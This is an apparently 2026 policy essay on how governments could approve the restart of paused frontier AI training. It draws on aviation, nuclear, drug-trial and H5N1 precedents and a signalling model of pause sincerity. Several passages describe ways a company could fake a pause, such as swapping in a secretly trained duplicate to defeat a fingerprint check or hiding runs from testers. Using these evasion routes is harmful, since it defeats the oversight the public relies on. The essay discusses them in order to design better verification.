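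The next federal step also relied on the companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

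None of the four layers is a government tester or concerns the pace of development. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

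The Accord has little effect on restarts. Greg Brockman signed it for OpenAI while the company's most advanced training was on hold, and the company resumed that training two days later. An external auditor of the kind the Accord describes might have checked the new safeguards, but OpenAI would not have needed the auditor's approval to restart.

Amodei has moved towards giving government a role in training decisions. In a June essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. By November, his proposals also covered work inside the company. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block internal training runs "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for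 AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A defined administrative process would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

A power to block training is weaker than a requirement to get approval, because it lets the company proceed until officials act. If they don't know that a run is about to resume, they can't block it in time. Another of Amodei's principles could help, since it requires a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally. But a company could argue that resuming an old run doesn't count as beginning one. Adding "or resumes" to the law would close that loophole, and requiring the company to send the assessment to the tester before the restart would give officials notice.

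The two principles on pacing would slow development without stopping it. One is a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before using it this way. The other would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

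These principles would be hard to enact. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any regulation. Supporters would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

### Three ways to give a tester a say

A law on restarts must first define which stops it covers. If it covered only declared pauses, a company could avoid review by calling its pause "maintenance", and companies that announced their pauses honestly would face the longest delays. A better law would apply after a specified event, such as a model gaining access to an outside system, and require the company to notify the tester within two days. The tester's role could then take one of three forms.

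The mildest option is published advice. The company sends its restart condition and test results to the tester, who publishes an opinion, but the company may restart whenever it likes. If the tester is slow, the company loses little because it doesn't have to wait, but the public bears the risk of a restart that nobody outside the company has examined. The advice still puts some pressure on the company, because a company that restarts after a public "not ready" will have trouble explaining any accident that follows.

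A tester that only gave advice could also help expose a faked pause, even without the power to search the company. It is a crime under US law to knowingly give a federal agency materially false information, so an executive would risk more by sending CAISI a false report than by publishing a vague blog post. The company could also send the tester a cryptographic fingerprint of the model on the first day of the pause. Before the restart, the tester would check that the copy about to resume training had the same fingerprint.

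A company could defeat that check by secretly training a duplicate, showing the tester the untouched original, and switching to the duplicate afterwards. To catch this, the tester could rerun a short stretch of the resumed training from the old copy and see whether it produces the new one. Randomness in training makes an exact match unlikely, so the tester would need to know how much difference is normal. The rerun wouldn't detect training on a separate model.

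A stronger design is approval by default, in which the company may restart after a fixed period unless the tester objects. US merger review works this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, wait, usually for 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

If restarts are approved by default at a deadline, a slow tester can delay the company only until then, after which the public bears the risk of a restart whose review is unfinished. Suppose the deadline is 14 days and reviews take 20 days on average, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. The chance that a review is unfinished at the deadline is exp(−14/20), or about 50 percent. If more staff cut the average to 10 days, the chance falls to about 25 percent. With too few staff, approval by default would often delay a restart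 briefly and then allow it without a completed review.

The law also has to say when the 14 days begin. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days. It would have lasted 14 if the period had begun when the halt did, and 25 if OpenAI had been allowed to apply only after finishing its repairs. A reasonable compromise would be to start the period on the first day of the halt but guarantee the tester at least five days with the final results. The period should also stop running while the tester waits for the company to answer questions. Otherwise, a company could send thousands of pages on the first day and the important log on the last.

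An application to restart creates a better record for catching a faked pause than a request for advice does. The law could require a named executive to sign a statement of which runs stopped and when, with the computing records attached. The tester could inspect any site and object over an unexplained gap in the records, but only if it found the gap before time ran out.

Under a full veto, training stays stopped until the tester approves it. Delay hurts the company and its customers, while a slow official loses almost nothing. The tester can withhold approval until the company has accounted for its chips, so it doesn't have to find a gap in the records by a deadline.

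A veto also makes faking a pause more attractive. A company that secretly keeps training doesn't need permission to restart, and it gains more from cheating if honest competitors wait months for approval. A veto therefore needs stronger inspection powers than the other designs, or it would mostly slow down the companies that obey it. The tester should be able to get records directly from cloud providers, visit data centres without notice and protect employees who report hidden runs.

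Approval by default would suit most of the pauses of 2026, which were short. A tester with enough staff could have checked the basic facts without making the pauses much longer. A veto is easier to justify when a company itself declares that a model has reached its most dangerous category, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI alone decided that it had met its own rule for continuing, and an outsider should share that decision.

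### Could a government do this well?

CAISI may be too small for the work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. METR alone had raised nearly that much in commitments in six months. The Congressional Research Service also found that the June order left the resources for much of its technical work unclear. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" in July, but his company's product had just received clearance, which gave him a reason to be polite.

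The best reply is that the government already has some of what it needs. OpenAI argued in a June policy blueprint that no private company can match the government's access to classified intelligence, its cybersecurity expertise or its secure computing environments. The cybersecurity expertise is especially relevant to a restart, because the NSA could mount a far stronger attack on a sealed training environment than most hired teams could. A company could make surviving that attack part of its restart condition. Licensed private testers, as Amodei proposes, could do the more routine work while officials still decided whether to approve the restart.

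Political pressure could push an official to approve a restart or to block one. A president who wants to stay ahead of China might demand a quick approval. Sacks warned in June that restricting access to advanced models departed from the president's strategy "at our peril". A president who disliked a company could instead keep its models idle. Basu described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". The June suspension is weak evidence of favouritism, since OpenAI faced a restriction two weeks later, but a company in Anthropic's position would inevitably wonder whether it was being singled out.

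A law can make interference harder by fixing the deadline, requiring written reasons and letting the company appeal to a court. These protections work better against an unfair refusal than an improper approval, because a company that wants to restart won't appeal against permission. Under approval by default, an official who gives in to pressure can do nothing until the deadline passes, which leaves no record. The law should require the tester to publish a signed decision in every case, or a signed statement that it ran out of time.

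Secrecy would make government approval less convincing to outsiders. According to an automated news summary from AskFuzz, the finished version of the June framework is unpublished, and its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. If restart approvals worked the same way, the public would learn that the company had passed a test, but not what the test measured or what result counted as passing.

Governments have good reason to classify hacking tests, because attackers could learn from the tasks and developers could train their models to pass them. But this doesn't justify keeping the whole decision secret. The tester could still publish which work stopped, whether the records support the company's dates, how many attempts the model needed and whether the tester agreed to the restart. If the pass mark had to stay secret, members of Congress with security clearance could check that officials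 had not lowered it during the review.

Companies may also gain too much influence over the people who test them. The draft of the June order asked for up to 90 days of review before release. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, and the final version allowed 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. DW reported that OpenAI said it was coordinating with officials to develop the framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

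This doesn't prove capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Developers know things about their own releases that officials need to hear, and 90 days is a long time when leading companies are only months apart. To limit developers' influence, the government could publish the requests companies make while it writes the rules, and bar testers from taking jobs at a company soon after reviewing it. It could also ask the UK institute to repeat the most important test, because British officials answer to a different government and have less to gain from an American company's lead.

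The hardest objection is that officials may refuse too often because they fear blame. If they approve a restart and the model then causes serious harm, the company will say that the government agreed it was safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restart has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and another month of testing would halve that chance. The extra month would reduce expected harm by $100 million. If the delay costs society $300 million, the official should approve the restart. But an official who expects blame for an accident and none for a delay will ask for the extra month anyway.

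A narrower approval would reduce this problem. The tester could certify that the company had met its published restart condition and that the records showed a real pause, without certifying that the model was safe. The company would remain liable if it had been careless. This fits Amodei's view, quoted by Mowshowitz, that responsibility should be apportioned according to fault.

Keeping the company liable is especially important because US law generally protects the government from lawsuits over officials' policy judgements. If approval protected the company too, injured people might have nobody to sue. But the government's protection has limits. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving required test data. Congress could list in a restart law the records and results that a tester must have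 before approving a restart. The government could then be liable if officials skipped a required step, but not merely because a careful judgement turned out to be wrong.

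## How do other industries decide when halted work may resume?

Regulators in other fields have long decided when halted work may resume. The table compares a voluntary pause in research on H5N1 bird flu, the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the shutdown of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the clinical hold, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to stop a drug trial.

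| | H5N1 research | Boeing 737 MAX | Davis-Besse | Clinical hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the work | 39 flu researchers | Aviation regulators | The owner, for refuelling; the nuclear regulator then kept it shut | The FDA |
| Who set the restart conditions, and when | An expert meeting that included the lead researchers, four weeks into the pause | The US regulator, during the grounding | The regulator, six months into the shutdown | The FDA, within 30 days of the hold |
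| Who decided that the work met them | National authorities set the laboratory rules; the researchers declared the pause over | Each country's regulator | The regulator | The FDA |
| How long it took | 369 days, instead of the planned 60 | 616 days in the United States | 751 days | Varies; the FDA must answer a complete response within 30 days |
| Whether people trusted the result | Critics wanted an independent assessment | Most regulators eventually agreed; many victims' families did not | Critics doubted the regulator as well as the owner | Outsiders often cannot judge, because the FDA's letters are usually confidential |

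### The flu researchers who ended their own pause

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop one kind of experiment for 60 days. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered H5N1 so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The virus did not spread between people, but it had killed more than half of the few who caught it (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

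The researchers defined the scope of their pause well. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP, 2012), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, quotes their letter, which said they would do no research that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and no experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. An AI company could copy this by covering both the training of new models and the use of dangerous ones it already has. Even so, many people thought all flu research had stopped. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) quotes a correction from Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. He said the pause affected only a handful of groups.

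The letter set a length for the pause but no condition for restarting the research. Fauci said researchers were concerned about an open-ended moratorium and called 60 days reasonable "as a start". Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues had worried a government might stop the research if they didn't. Michael Osterholm, who sat on the board that advised the US government about such work, praised the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days.

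In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 experts, who extended the pause indefinitely and set a condition for ending it. *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) states that the pause would last until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for the research. The restart therefore depended on someone other than the researchers, but an authority could meet the condition by writing any rules, strict or lax. Canada decided that the work needed the highest level of laboratory containment. A Dutch commission advised that the next level down, with the extra precautions already in Fouchier's permit, was still appropriate. Both countries had clarified their conditions, and Fouchier's laboratory could restart under much the same rules as before. Those rules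 may have been adequate all along, as he believed, but the condition did not require anyone to show that they were.

Fouchier and Kawaoka were among the 22 experts at the meeting, along with representatives of Fauci's institute. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, said in CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) that how safe is safe enough is "a values question for society", not one for experts "who have a horse in the race". Ilaria Capua, who had signed the January letter, said in June that a "central strategic question" was whether the experiments should continue at all. The restart condition could not settle that question because it covered only how to do the experiments safely.

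On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists, including Capua, declared the pause over. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They told other scientists not to resume work in countries that had yet to decide on conditions, including the United States, or anywhere with US funding. Fouchier expected to resume within weeks the work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules. Although the pause was voluntary, the US government could hold back research that it funded.

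In CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), the molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible". He objected that nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that handpicked panellists had dominated the official meetings. An editorial in Nature, which had published Kawaoka's study, described a similar perception that the debate had happened "largely behind closed doors" and been dominated by scientists and funders with "vested interests in the outcome", as quoted by MDedge. Osterholm trusted the two laboratories but worried that less careful ones might repeat their work.

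The researchers were more open than the AI companies about timing. They announced both the stop and the restart on the day each happened, so the public was not left wondering for weeks whether the pause was still in effect.

The United States issued its rules on 21 February 2013, four weeks after the pause ended. They set seven mandatory criteria for funding this kind of H5N1 research, including that there be no safer way to answer the same question. They also gave the final decision to officials above the agency that wanted to fund the work. After accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped funding a wider group of experiments until it had adopted a new policy. During the halt, a private contractor carried out the kind of risk-benefit analysis the critics had wanted. The health department resumed funding in December 2017, more than three years after it stopped.

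Even then, the new review covered little. Epstein counts four proposals that the department reviewed in seven years. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might qualify. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the work it was meant for. A law on AI restarts could have the same problem if companies decide which stops it covers. In July 2026, the Trump administration announced an end to federal funding of "dangerous" research of this type, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, so the question Capua raised in 2012 is still in dispute.

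### Clearing the 737 MAX, one aircraft at a time

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March 2019.

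When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it had no restart conditions for the aircraft, but it did have rules for airliners, and it then worked out how the MAX fell short of them. Its final review (FAA, 2020) listed seven safety issues, what Boeing had to achieve on each, and how Boeing had done so. Three concerned the flight-control software MCAS. The new version compares two sensors and won't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and it always leaves the pilots enough control to recover. Boeing also had to revise the pilots' emergency procedures, fix a sensor warning that had worked only if the airline bought an optional display, and add a monitor to catch faulty commands from the flight computers. The seventh issue was sensor repair, because a workshop had wrongly calibrated the sensor on the first aircraft that crashed.

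The investigation also found problems that had not caused either crash. A review of the whole system showed the need for the computer monitor. Boeing also had to move some wiring after finding that it broke the FAA's separation rules. A narrower restart condition, such as "MCAS no longer relies on one sensor", would have let the aircraft return with both faults.

An FAA board tested a first version of the new software for Boeing's 737 MAX and concluded that pilots didn't need extra flight training, on the condition that the software stayed the same. Boeing then changed the software several times, so the board had to test it again, this time with regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe. In September 2020, they decided that pilots did need training in a simulator. AI evaluators could attach the same condition to a test result, so that it lapses if the company changes the model or its safeguards.

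More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time. The agency ran about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. It relied mostly on the company's evidence, as an AI tester probably would, but it could demand any test and made every finding of compliance itself instead of delegating some to Boeing. A separate board of experts who had no part in the original approval checked the proposed fixes. According to FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency addressed all of the board's return-to-service recommendations before lifting the grounding. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, also took the new training and flew the aircraft for two hours. This added little technical evidence, but few officials take a similar personal risk on their own decisions.

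The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020 after approving a design, but no existing aircraft could carry passengers until it matched that design. Airlines had to install the software, move the wires and train their pilots. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that they had to test the sensors on each aircraft and make a readiness flight before returning it to service. Boeing had built more aircraft during the grounding, and FAA staff inspected each of these in person before certifying it.

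The American decision did not bind other countries. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, each country is responsible for the aircraft on its own register. All the regulators reviewed the same data from Boeing, but they didn't always interpret it the same way. They disagreed, for example, about the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall and can distract pilots when it goes off by mistake. The FAA tested a procedure that let pilots stop it by pulling a circuit breaker. In 42 test cases, its crews could not reach the breaker with their belts properly fastened, and one crew member had to leave his seat. The FAA rejected the procedure as more dangerous than the distraction, while Canada and Europe allowed it.

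EASA, the European regulator, cleared the MAX in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, and required each aircraft to make a test flight without passengers before its first commercial flight. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The FAA kept some influence over these decisions. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) warned that the FAA would restrict foreign aircraft in US airspace if their regulators did not require the new design or something at least as safe.

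The independent decisions mattered because the FAA had approved the original design and needed others to confirm its judgement. They did not persuade everyone. Fortune (2020) reported that families of the Ethiopian victims still called the plane unsafe with the fixes, and Flying (2020) reported criticism of the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault, and the FAA grounded part of the fleet again. The fault was unrelated to MCAS, so it did not show that the 2020 fixes had failed. But the long review had examined the plane's design and software, so travellers could not rely on it as a judgement of Boeing's factories.

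### A public checklist for a nuclear plant

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant shut down on 16 February 2002 for refuelling and an inspection. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at the bottom of the hole only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the high-pressure water.

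The plant was already shut, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed to make sure that nobody restarted it too soon. On 13 March, it sent the owner, FirstEnergy, a letter recording the company's commitment not to restart without the NRC's approval. The commitment was voluntary in form, but the NRC could have issued an order if FirstEnergy had refused or changed its mind. An AI company could make the same promise in a letter to a government tester, though the tester would have no power to issue such an order.

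At the end of April, the NRC set up an oversight panel of its own managers and inspectors. In August, the panel published a restart checklist, which it later revised in public. The checklist covered the causes of the damage, the replacement of the lid, the condition of the emergency cooling systems, the company's programmes for finding and fixing faults, and the operators' readiness. Inspectors had to examine the work before the panel would close an item. The panel also met FirstEnergy in public, usually near the plant, so residents could hear which items remained open and ask why.

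As with the MAX, engineers found further problems during the halt. FirstEnergy had expected to replace a lid and restart within the year, but engineers found that after an accident, debris might block the emergency cooling system or damage its pumps, and the company had to modify both.

The checklist also covered how the company was run, because FirstEnergy's own investigation had concluded that managers put production ahead of safety. The panel had no pass mark for this. It relied on staff surveys, interviews and inspectors' observations of people at work, and would not accept a new lid in place of that evidence. In the autumn of 2003, operators held the plant at normal temperature and pressure for a week, without starting the reactor, to look for leaks. In December, inspectors found weaknesses in the operators' readiness and had to come back. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004,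 after a shutdown of just over two years.

Oversight continued after approval. The panel stayed in place until 2005, and the NRC ordered FirstEnergy to pay for independent assessments of its operations, engineering and safety culture every year for five years. By 2010, the replacement lid had also developed cracks, but this time a scheduled inspection found them before they caused serious corrosion.

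Many critics distrusted the NRC as much as they distrusted the company. In late 2001, its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The public checklist helped because critics could ask about a particular pump or survey instead of relying on the NRC's general assurance.

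FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries later convicted two former employees. An AI executive who lied to a federal tester about a pause could also be punished, but these penalties came years after the NRC had relied on the false statements, and a physical inspection revealed the hole.

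### Drug trials and the regulator's deadline

The FDA can order a clinical hold on a proposed or ongoing trial. Its regulations list the grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. Unless participants are in immediate and serious danger, the agency tries to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. It can also order a partial hold, for example by letting current patients continue a treatment while barring the company from enrolling new ones.

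The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly give the reasons for the hold, and the FDA must send a full written explanation within 30 days. That letter lists the deficiencies the company has to correct, so it in effect contains the restart condition. Once the company has addressed them all, it submits a complete response. The FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or keep it, and must give its reasons in writing.

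If the FDA misses this deadline, the trial stays stopped. The company can't resume without permission, as under a full veto, but the FDA breaks a rule if it doesn't answer in time. The time limit starts only when the company's response is complete, so a company gains nothing by applying before it has fixed the problems. The FDA also decides whether a response is complete, which the company may dispute.

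A company planning a new drug's first trial sends its plans to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. If the FDA puts a trial on hold, however, the company may not resume it until the agency explicitly agrees. This stricter rule makes sense because a hold means that somebody has already found a specific reason for concern. A legislature could adopt the same distinction for AI by letting ordinary training runs begin after a notice period, while requiring explicit approval to resume any run that a company stopped after a dangerous incident.

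A vaccine trial in 2020 shows how the process works when a company has already paused voluntarily. AstraZeneca stopped its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide on 6 September after a British participant developed an unexplained illness. The British regulator allowed the trial there to resume within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, nearly seven weeks after the pause began. Each regulator made its own decision, so AstraZeneca could not use the British approval to restart the American trial.

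The public sees much less of this than it saw at Davis-Besse. The FDA generally treats an experimental drug's file as confidential, so people often learn of a hold and the reasons for it from the company, whose account can be incomplete. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared the agency's letters refusing to approve new drugs with the companies' announcements, and found that the announcements matched only about 14 percent of the statements in the letters. The study covered refusals rather than holds, but a company describing a hold has the same reasons to leave things out.

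### What would work for AI training

In the three regulated cases, the authorities wrote detailed restart conditions after the work had stopped. This was credible because the rules already settled who would write the conditions and who would judge the result. An AI company that can't predict its next failure could likewise agree beforehand that an outside body will write the list of repairs once investigators know the cause. The company then couldn't choose an easy list, and wouldn't have to guess the right one in advance.

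The list of restart conditions should be able to grow. At both Boeing and Davis-Besse, investigators who looked beyond the original fault found others that needed repair. This conflicts a little with the wish for a fixed condition, since a company could fear that the outside body will never stop adding items. The FDA's practice of stating all its reasons in writing gives some protection. So does revising the list in public, as the NRC did, because the regulator then has to explain each item it adds.

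AI training has a partial equivalent to the inspection of individual aircraft. Unlike aircraft, copies of a model with the same weights are identical, so they don't each need testing. But the safeguards depend on the computers around the model, and a monitor that works in one cluster may be missing or wrongly configured in another. An inspector could approve the design of a secure training environment once, then require a short check of each cluster before training resumes there. OpenAI did something similar with its paused workloads in August 2026, but it checked them itself.

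Oversight that continues after a restart should be easy to apply to AI. Yearly assessments like Davis-Besse's would be too slow, because a model may be obsolete within months, but an embedded evaluator could keep issuing weekly statements after training resumed.

Other features are harder to copy. The regulators had legal powers that AI testers lack, and the halted work was easier to see. Anyone can tell whether an airline is carrying passengers on a MAX. A nuclear plant has NRC inspectors working on site, and it sends power to the grid when it restarts. A drug trial needs doctors, hospitals and patients. A training run is harder to detect because it needs only computers, which look the same from outside whatever they are doing.

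The biggest difference between AI and these industries may be that AI lacks settled engineering standards. The FAA was able to reject the circuit-breaker procedure partly because an existing rule requires that pilots between 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches tall be able to reach the controls with their belts fastened. Nobody has a rule that precise for whether a model will behave as intended. The NRC had no such rule for safety culture either, but it put safety culture on its checklist, gathered several kinds of evidence and made a judgement in public. AI testers could treat alignment the same way.

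An aircraft design and a reactor lid also stay the same after approval, or change only with permission, whereas training is meant to change the model. A drug trial is a better comparison. When the FDA lifts a hold, it decides that the known risks of continuing are reasonable and that the doctors are watching for the right signs. It does not certify that the drug is safe, because the trial exists to find that out. Permission to resume training would be a similar decision, although the people an escaped model might harm, unlike participants in a drug trial, have not consented to the risk.

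Of the four cases, the H5N1 pause is the most like a voluntary AI pause because it had few of the regulators' advantages. The researchers chose when to stop, helped write the restart condition and declared that it had been met. Nobody inspected their laboratories to confirm that the experiments had stopped.

Even so, the scientists had two reasons to keep their word that an AI company pausing alone would not have. First, the few groups doing the work all stopped together, so none lost ground to a rival by waiting. Second, a scientist gains little from a secret experiment, because the reward comes from publishing it, with methods and dates that colleagues can question. An AI company can profit from a training run it never discloses.

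## Does a longer pause show that a company is sincere?

Every week of a real pause costs an AI company money and lets its rivals catch up. According to eWeek, Nick Moës, who directs the AI policy organisation The Future Society, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down and its rivals did not. A company that was worried about its model should therefore be willing to pause longer than one that paused only for appearances. If so, outsiders could judge a pause by its length. Nolan compared Anthropic's pause of several weeks with OpenAI's two-week pause, and readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic was more serious.

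A longer pause is some evidence that a company is sincere. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the company loses each week, which outsiders rarely know, and on whether it has really stopped development.

### A small signalling model

Economists have studied how an act that takes effort can reveal something hidden. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Even if education teaches nothing useful, it can help employers judge productivity, as long as less productive people need more effort to get it. If everyone needed the same effort, productive and unproductive people would study equally long, and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

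Outsiders can judge whether a company is sincere from the length of its pause only if each week hurts a sincere company less than an insincere one. Here, a sincere company values the safety work it does during the pause, while an insincere company wants only the reputation it gains from pausing.

The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. Being believed is worth *B* = 600 to either company. A week of real pause costs *k* = 100 in lost progress. A week of safety work is worth *v* = 40 to the sincere company and nothing to the insincere one.

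The insincere company gains *B* − *kT* from a pause of *T* weeks. This is negative once *T* exceeds *B*/*k*, which is 6 weeks, so the company would not pause for longer. The sincere company gains *B* − (*k* − *v*)*T*, because the safety work makes up for part of what it loses each week. It would pause for up to *B*/(*k* − *v*), which is 10 weeks. Only a pause of more than 6 weeks and at most 10 distinguishes the two companies. A two-week pause does not, because both would gain from it.

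So far, we have assumed that the insincere company really stops work. Suppose instead that it secretly continues 80 percent of the work. The pause then costs it 20 a week instead of 100, and it can keep up the pretence for 30 weeks. The sincere company would give up after 10, so it can't prove its sincerity by pausing longer. A 15-week pause would even be a bad sign, since only the insincere company would last that long.

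The encyclopedia article *Signalling (economics)* notes that recent work counts possible penalties among the costs of a signal. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody exposes the secret work, and that exposure costs the company 1,000, including the trust it had gained. The expected penalty is 500. This leaves the cheating company an expected 100 from being believed, which covers only 5 weeks of a faked pause at 20 a week. An insincere company could still pause for real for up to 6 weeks, so a pause of 6 to 10 weeks again separates sincere companies from insincere ones.

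The table shows what each company can expect to gain or lose, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, really stops | +480 | +120 | −120 |
| Insincere, really stops | +400 | −200 | −600 |
| Insincere, secretly continues, no detection | +560 | +440 | +360 |
| Insincere, secretly continues, 50 percent chance of detection | +60 | −60 | −140 |

The result is sensitive to the chance of detecting cheating. If that chance falls from 50 to 40 percent, a company can gain by faking a pause of up to 10 weeks, which is also the longest pause a sincere company can sustain. No pause length would then distinguish the two. Losing access to a few important records could reduce an evaluator's chance of detecting cheating by that much.

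A longer pause also gives evaluators more chances to catch a company that is cheating. If they have a 10 percent chance of exposing secret work each week, a fake pause is no longer worthwhile for the company after a little over 6 weeks, when the total chance of exposure reaches about 48 percent.

Even if evaluators were certain that a two-week halt was real, it would not help outsiders judge the company's motive, because an insincere company would still gain 400 from it. Outsiders can learn something about sincerity from the length of a pause, but only after someone has verified that the work stopped.

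Some experimental evidence suggests that a signal's credibility depends partly on the size of its cost. The political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes sunk costs, tied hands, instalment costs and reducible costs. In Quek's experiments, each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but reducible costs could do so even when it was low. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four mechanisms to AI. It describes instalment costs as those the sender will incur in the future, and reducible costs as those the sender incurs at the start but can offset over time.

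A pause can combine several of these costs. The weeks a company has already paused are a sunk cost, and any further weeks it has promised are instalment costs. Money spent on a more secure training environment is partly a reducible cost, because the company should have fewer accidents later. If Quek's result carries over from international relations to AI companies, spending on such repairs might persuade people at less expense to the company than extra weeks of waiting.

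### When the length of a pause misleads

A company loses little by pausing a stalled project. If its engineers cannot get a training run to work, stopping the run might lose the company 10 a week instead of 100. An insincere company could then keep up the pause for 60 weeks without secret training, and an evaluator would truthfully report that the run had stopped.

Pausing a healthy project can also cost less than it appears to. During its capacity shortage in September, for example, OpenAI could have used chips from a halted run to serve customers. A pause may also help a company keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If benefits like these reduced the weekly cost from 100 to 70, an insincere company could bear a pause of about 8.6 weeks. Someone who still believed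 the limit was 6 weeks would wrongly trust the company after a 7-week pause.

Outsiders also may not know how much a company would gain by being believed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock-market listings. If a reputation for safety added 1 percent to a trillion-dollar valuation, it would be worth $10 billion. If pausing cost $100 million a week, an insincere company could pause for 100 weeks before its losses exceeded that gain. A company that large would probably lose more than $100 million a week, so the true limit may be much lower. Still, investors should be less impressed by a pause just before a listing than by an equally long one at another time.

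The example also assumes, probably too simply, that safety work is worth nothing to an insincere company. Albergotti wrote that "safety is the product", because OpenAI will not last long if it sells unreliable models. If a week of safety work were worth 30 to the insincere company and 40 to the sincere one, only pauses of between about 8.6 and 10 weeks would separate them. If it were worth 40 to both, no pause length would. But being unable to tell the companies apart may not matter much to the public, since the models get repaired even if the company's motive is to sell them.

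A sincere company may pause only briefly because the fault was easy to fix. If it finishes the repair in two weeks, further safety work is worth nothing to it, so each extra week costs the full $100 million. The longest pause it would accept then falls from 10 weeks to 6.8. It could still outlast an insincere company, but only by keeping development stopped for more than four weeks after the repair, at a cost of over $400 million.

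Rewarding longer pauses therefore puts efficient companies at a disadvantage. A company with excellent engineers might have to waste a month to earn the trust that a slower company earned while it was still working. Companies would also have a reason to repair slowly, or to announce a long halt to something they would hardly miss. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor draws a similar lesson from Spence. A free market can produce too much information, because what people learn from a signal may be worth less to society than the resources used to send it.

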